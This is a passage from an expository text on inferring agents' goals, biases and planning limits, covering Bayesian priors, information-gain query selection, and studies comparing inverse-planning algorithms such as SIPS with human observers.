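An observer who has seen few of a person's actions can also use what it knows about other people. If 80 per cent of earlier guests wanted tea and 20 per cent coffee, the prior odds of 4 to 1 are equivalent to 1.39 nats of evidence for tea. That is slightly less than an average step provides at β = 1, but as much as 11 steps provide at β = 0.25. A good prior therefore helps most when the person's own actions provide little evidence.

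The observer also has to decide how quickly to abandon the prior as it gets to know the person. The rule that gave exact predictions for ToMnet's simplest agents also works here. It treats the earlier guests as if they were m extra cups served to the new one:

P(tea next) = (0.8 × m + cups of tea so far) ÷ (m + all cups so far)

If the new guest's first cup is coffee, the probability of tea next time falls to 0.73 with m = 10 and to 0.40 with m = 1. The right value of m depends on how much people differ. If nearly everyone drinks only tea or only coffee, m should be small, because one cup is then strong evidence of what a guest will drink next. To choose m, the observer therefore needs several observations of each earlier guest, since one cup each would give the average but not the variation between guests.

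Almost all the extra computation happens before the observer meets the new person. For drinks, this computation is only counting, but for reward functions the observer has to infer the preferences of everyone in the earlier group. ValueWalk would need about 22 hours on one processor to do this for 100 people, at 13 minutes per person on a grid of 144 squares.

A learned prior can mislead the observer about unusual people. It also can't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because a bias that everybody shares looks just like a shared preference. If all the earlier guests underestimated how long cooking takes, the prior would make it seem that people enjoy eating late.

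### Inferring the agent's limits along with its goal

The observer can infer β instead of fixing it. Suppose it considers β = 0.25 and β = 2 equally likely. After one step right in the corridor, the posterior for B is 0.80, compared with 0.98 if β is fixed at 2. If the agent then steps left, the two goals are equally likely again, but the probability of β = 0.25 rises to 0.93 because an agent with β = 2 would rarely turn round. A second step left is therefore weak evidence and raises the posterior for A only to 0.65, whereas fixing β at 2 would raise it to 0.98.

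This protection takes little computation when the costs-to-go are for an agent that acts perfectly after the current step. These costs don't depend on β, so the observer can reuse the same plans and recalculate only the probabilities. Accounting for limits on planning itself takes more computation. An agent that looks two steps ahead has different costs-to-go from one that looks three steps ahead, so the observer has to plan separately for each horizon. With 20 goals, three horizons and two memory sizes, the observer has 120 combinations to plan for instead of 20.

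Some biases produce behavior that a plain preference would not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Owain Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available immediately. Such a model could explain why someone takes a longer route to avoid a vending machine but buys chocolate whenever they have to pass it. Someone who simply liked chocolate would have no reason for the detour. But the observer can only find biases that its designer included in the model.

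The observer can also watch the person do tasks with known goals, learn how they plan, and use that planner when the goal is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this approach and another that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the person's behaviour. They consider the second a promising first try. Each approach relies on an assumption that behaviour can't confirm. The first assumes that the person plans the same way in both kinds of task, and the second assumes that they are nearly rational to begin with.

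### Choosing what to watch

An observer that can choose the situation can avoid wasting observations. The standard measure is the expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the observation

Uncertainty here is entropy, also in nats. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 0.69. If the agent starts between them, observing one step at β = 1 reduces this to 0.37 on average, a gain of 0.33 nats. If both goals lie in the same direction from its starting point, the gain is zero.

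PAC-EIG, Bajgar and colleagues' method for requesting expert demonstrations, uses this measure. Its goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's return is within ε of the best possible. It requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about whether the current choice of action in each state is correct, nearly correct or clearly worse than each alternative. A demonstration is of little use where the observer already knows what to do, even if the exact rewards there are uncertain.

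The researchers tested a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to the states the policy will often visit. Each grid had 100 squares with random rewards and two possible starting points, and each request revealed a single action by an expert with β = 4. Across 16 such grids, the policy had no remaining loss after 50 requests and met the target with both ε and δ at 0.1. PAC-EIG without the weighting did worse, as did methods designed to learn the whole reward function and methods that queried the starts with the largest plausible losses. On smaller grids where the agent could start anywhere, the better methods performed about equally well.

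The bound on the number of demonstrations guarantees that learning doesn't get stuck, but it isn't a useful estimate of how many a task needs. It wasn't meant to be tight, and with the settings of the 100-square test it comes to about nine trillion demonstrations.

Choosing the next request took almost no time, but updating the posterior by MCMC took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes per request. Fifty requests on the largest grid therefore took about four hours on one processor. Faster methods such as QVIRL can shorten the updates. The experiments gave the observer the correct β. An observer with the wrong β would misjudge both what it had learned and what to ask next.

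Dubey and colleagues used the same measure to design tests of how people plan. In their clicking game, the observer must identify which of six combinations of planning horizon and memory a simulated player has. If all six are equally likely, the entropy is 1.79 nats.

| Depth of the tree | Expected information gain | Correct combination ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 nats | 17% |
| 3 | 0.97 nats | 65% |
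| 4 | 1.32 nats | 80% |
| 5 | 1.40 nats | 88% |

All six kinds of player behave alike on the shallowest tree, so exact inference does no better there than guessing. The deepest tree gives the most information in total, but the three-level tree gives the most per click for four of the six kinds, which matters if the players are people with limited patience.

To evaluate the four trees exactly, the researchers simulated 120 sets of games on each and calculated the likelihood of every set under all six combinations, for a total of 2,880 likelihoods. Their neural network ranks the trees without these calculations, but computing the exact posteriors for the 960 examples in its largest training set took 5,760 likelihoods, twice as many. The network would save computation only if there were many more designs to compare. For these four trees, the rule "use the deepest one" gave the same ranking without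 any inference.

An assistant could in principle have its user play such a game first, then use the inferred limits to interpret what the user does elsewhere. But Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that people's strategic reasoning changes with the environment, so someone who looks only one step ahead in a clicking game may still plan a dinner hours in advance.

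## How the algorithms compare with human observers

An algorithm could equal people at goal inference by giving the true goal as high a probability, answering as fast, considering as few hypotheses, or performing as well in an unfamiliar setting. Success in one of these ways doesn't imply success in another. Most studies with people instead measure whether the algorithm's probabilities rise and fall with people's ratings, and a model can do well on that measure while being wrong about the goal. In one Block Words puzzle, most people didn't think of the hidden word, "chump", until the last step, so a model that matched them perfectly would also have missed it until then.

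The usual measure of agreement is correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers move together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale. If people give a goal probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at three moments, and a model gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the correlation is 1. But a robot that acts only when the probability is above 0.8 would act on the model's last answer and not on people's.

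### Watching an agent in a maze

In the 2009 experiments of Baker and colleagues, people watched a dot move through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Sixteen people judged the current goal, and another 16 saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted the agent's route from a new starting point. The correlations with people's judgments were:

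| Model of the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row shows a simple heuristic that ignores everything before the agent's most recent move. It came within 0.01 of the best model in the first experiment because most of the 99 clips showed an agent taking a fairly direct path, for which nearly any sensible method gives the same answer.

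The models differed on the clips that had a wall with a gap in it. In some of these clips, the agent went around the wall, and its next few moves fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The heuristic rated them about equally. People were evidently using the earlier part of the path, but there were too few of these clips to change the overall correlation much.

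No single model was best in all three experiments, and Baker and colleagues fitted the parameters separately each time. For the model with changing goals, the best-fitting β fell from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, although the agents took the same paths. They suggest that judging in retrospect was harder, or that the instructions made the agents seem less predictable. Either way, a β fitted to people's ratings partly reflects the raters, so an assistant can't simply use it as a measure of how reliably agents act.

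### Watching an agent make mistakes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study of Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the particle filter that assumes agents plan only a few steps at a time. Eight people watched ten runs in the maze of doors, keys and gems, including six in which the agent acted inefficiently or failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the inverse reinforcement learning baseline. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem. People and SIPS then switched to blue as the likelier goal, but the baseline still rated yellow more likely, because it assumes a Boltzmann agent, which quite often undoes its own moves. The size of the gap between the two correlations is less informative, because the baseline's settings prevented it from quickly assigning high probability to any goal.

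Alanqary and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fitting the Boltzmann model's noise to people's answers. After exclusions, they had 18 participants in the maze and 27 in Block Words. Their own model, which allows for mistaken goals, plans and actions, reached correlations of 0.87 and 0.86. In the maze, both people and this model identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent wasted its key on the first door, even though people could see that the gem was now out of reach. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model also matched people well on short-sighted plans, because the agent had to undo only one or two actions in those clips and its bad planning looked like a slip.

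Participants could infer the goal without knowing what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether the agent had made a mistake, people noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent in Block Words, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time. The model has to simulate each kind of mistake explicitly, using thousands of particles, so it describes people's conclusions much better than it explains how they reach them so quickly.

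### Guessing a word without a list

The Block Words study in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* came closer to testing how many hypotheses people consider. Each of 100 participants watched eight of 16 puzzles. At every pause, they could type words they thought the agent might be spelling and delete earlier guesses. If a participant had listed four words, each word got a probability of 0.25.

With hundreds of possible words, a correlation would reward a model for agreeing that most of them have a probability of zero. The study therefore used intersection over union (IoU):

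IoU = the sum, over words, of the smaller of the two probabilities ÷ the sum, over words, of the larger

Suppose people give "pink" and "sink" 0.5 each, and a model gives "pink" and "link" 0.5 each. The smaller probabilities add up to 0.5 and the larger ones to 1.5, so the IoU is 0.33. The results were:

| Compared with people's average guesses | IoU |
|---|---|
| Word completion without inverse planning | 0.30 to 0.32 |
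| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 5 to 50 particles | 0.34 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.35 |
| One half of the participants against the other | 0.44 |

The difference between 0.34 and 0.35 is too small to show that people use two hypotheses instead of 50. The variation between answers is better evidence, because separate runs with two particles differed from one another about as much as people did, whereas exact inference gives the same answer every time. The model's prediction was an average over 100 runs, so the study compared a group of two-particle observers with a group of people.

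Even with only two particles, the model does a lot of computation. After every action, it proposes two new goals and replays the earlier actions for each, which can take 12,800 search steps over ten actions. Nobody has shown that people do anything similar.

Some puzzles were garden paths, named after sentences whose opening words mislead the reader. The agent's first moves seemed to spell one word but were preparation for another. In one of these puzzles, people and the two-particle model still gave a high probability to "atom" and "custom" at the eighth action. An observer with only a few guesses can keep a poor one because it hasn't thought of a better one, which can't happen to an observer that considers every word from the start. People held on to such guesses even longer than the model with many particles did, perhaps because they don't look for new ideas after every action. Of 800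 responses, the study left out 139 in which the participant added guesses but never removed any. If some of those participants were stuck on their early guesses, people are more prone to this error than the results suggest.

People did more than complete words, though. When the agent put *m* on top of *f*, they realised that "make" and "fake" had become less likely than "take". The results of the models with inverse planning also reflected this change, while those from word completion alone did not.

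The study also showed that a more accurate algorithm can match people less well. A slower planning setting based on A* search raised the average probability that exact inference gave the true word from 0.153 to 0.186, but it matched people's guesses slightly less well than the simpler search did. The A* setting is the better choice for an assistant if there is time to run it, while a psychologist has reason to prefer the simpler search.

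### Why one sample might be enough

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that people approximate Bayesian inference by drawing very few hypotheses from the posterior, often just one, and acting on those. One piece of evidence is how people answer questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer is close to the Bayesian one, but individual answers are spread out much like the posterior. Exact Bayesian observers with the same knowledge would all give the same answer.

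Their cost-benefit calculation starts with a choice between two options, one of which is right with probability p, where p is at least 0.5. An observer who knows p always picks that option and is right with probability p. An observer who draws k samples picks the option that most of them favour. If q is the probability that the majority favours the better option, this observer is right with probability

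q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

After one step left in the corridor at β = 1, p is 0.88, so the exact observer is right 88 per cent of the time. For an observer that draws a single sample, q equals p, so it is right with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79.

Samples take time that the observer could spend on the next decision. Suppose each sample takes one second, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1:

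| Samples | Correct answers | Points per hour if acting takes 5 seconds | Points per hour if acting takes 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 200 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 180 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 154 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 72.7% | 117 | 15.0 |
| 25 | 74.1% | 58 | 13.9 |

Even unlimited samples would raise accuracy only to 75 per cent. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement, so Vul and colleagues found that, given these rewards, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. This kind of argument is called resource rationality, which defines the best method as the one that earns the most reward after a deduction for the time and effort of thinking.

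The theory predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples from how often people chose the more likely outcome, and found a correlation of 0.61 between that number and the money at stake (both on a logarithmic scale). The experiments also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

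The calculation applies less well to goal inference. Vul and colleagues assume that people can draw samples from the true posterior in a fixed time, but for an observer with many possible goals, obtaining even one such sample may be the hard part. The best number of samples also grows with the number of options, and it rose to as many as 75 with up to 32 options and very quick samples. The calculation also covers only the choice of an answer. A robot deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know how probable the goal is, and it can't determine from a single sample whether that probability is 0.55 or 0.95.

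### What a good fit leaves open

Vul and colleagues quote an objection from Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, who would have accepted an account with 20 samples per person as essentially Bayesian but considered one with two samples a different theory. People's answers could also vary because each person remembers only two or three baking times, even if nobody samples from a mental distribution. Their combined answers would then reflect the distribution of baking times, although no individual knew it.

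Different algorithms can also predict exactly the same choices. Suppose one observer keeps drawing samples until one option is two votes ahead. It chooses the better option with probability

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

Another observer squares the posterior odds and draws a single sample from the resulting distribution. Its probability of choosing the better option follows the same formula and is 0.84 when p is 0.7. The two observers therefore can't be distinguished by their choices, however many are recorded. Response times might distinguish them, since the first observer needs about 3.4 samples on average and the second needs only one.

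It can be hard to tell from people's behavior which algorithm they use. *Fast and Accurate Learning When Making Discrete Numerical Estimates* describes earlier work in which people's estimates were consistent both with averaging several samples and with drawing one sample from a sharpened posterior. A later experiment used a prior with two separate peaks, for which the two methods make different predictions, and the sharpened posterior fitted better. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* found that people's strategy resembled Bayesian inference with imperfections, but it could not identify most of the possible causes of those imperfections because its models were too hard to tell apart.

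Chandra and colleagues asked 200 people to make inferences from single images, such as an agent standing next to a green key, or lettered blocks left on a table when a fire alarm interrupted someone. People inferred which gem the agent wanted, or which blocks the person had already touched, and their answers correlated strongly with the model's. Both backward tracing and rejection sampling approach the same posterior if they draw enough samples, so this agreement isn't enough to tell which one people use. Backward tracing is the more plausible account because it needs far fewer samples, and Chandra and colleagues propose eye-tracking experiments to test which method people use. They left out some positions where the agent had no reason to be, because repeated questions about them confused participants. The results therefore don't show how well the model matches people when an agent does something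 very odd.

Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects to the assumption that a rational observer with limited resources should approximate the Bayesian answer. A simple heuristic can sometimes do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources. An observer can also save effort by changing what it represents, for example by tracking which way a shopper is walking instead of every shop the shopper might want. The latest-step heuristic requires no memory of the path, yet it agreed almost perfectly with people in the first maze experiment. Its failure at the gap in the wall is evidence that people do more than apply this heuristic, but not that they do so by sampling.

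### Speed and prior knowledge

Most of these experiments paused the animation while people answered, so they don't directly compare the algorithms' speed with people's. Open-ended SIPS with two particles can keep up with a person stacking blocks, but it may still infer the goal more slowly than a human observer would.

The tasks were also small, and the algorithms received a complete description of each one. Baker and colleagues gave their models the cost of each move, which participants had to assume from general knowledge. People can infer a stranger's goals in an unfamiliar kitchen without being given such a description, so these experiments don't show that the algorithms match people in new settings.

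### Everyday situations

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, tested inverse planning on written stories about ordinary life, in six experiments with 1,554 participants. In one story, two people at a food truck bite from the same burrito. Most readers would infer that they are a couple or close friends. To capture this, the model adds a social cost to the usual physical one:

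cost of an action = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much the action exposes people to each other, for example through bodily contact. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly the discomfort falls as intimacy rises.

Suppose sharing bites has a risk of 4, γ is 1, and the only alternative is fetching a knife, which takes an effort of 1. The penalty for sharing is then 0.4 for close friends, whose intimacy is 0.9, and 3.2 for colleagues, whose intimacy is 0.2. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the friends share with probability 0.65 and the colleagues with probability 0.10. If the two relationships were equally likely beforehand, seeing the pair share raises the probability that they are friends to 0.87. If fetching the knife takes an effort of 4, the same observation raises it only to 0.59, because colleagues would probably share too.

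The observer therefore has to know what else the pair could have done. Chen and colleagues use a language model to suggest a few alternative actions and rate each one for effort, risk and how well it satisfies the pair's desires. The Bayesian calculation then compares only those actions. They argue that inverse planning is a more plausible account of human thought if people apply it to a short list like this instead of everything the agent could have done.

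The model captured people's inferences about desires, physical surroundings and relationships, including in stories that Chen and colleagues had not used to fit it. They also compared it with one version that left out discomfort and another that used only discomfort. These comparisons can show whether effort and discomfort both matter to people's judgments, but not whether people list alternatives the way a language model does. A language model trained on human writing may also already reflect many of the judgments it helps predict. In addition, the stories told participants what the pair did, whereas someone watching at the food truck would have to infer it from what they saw.
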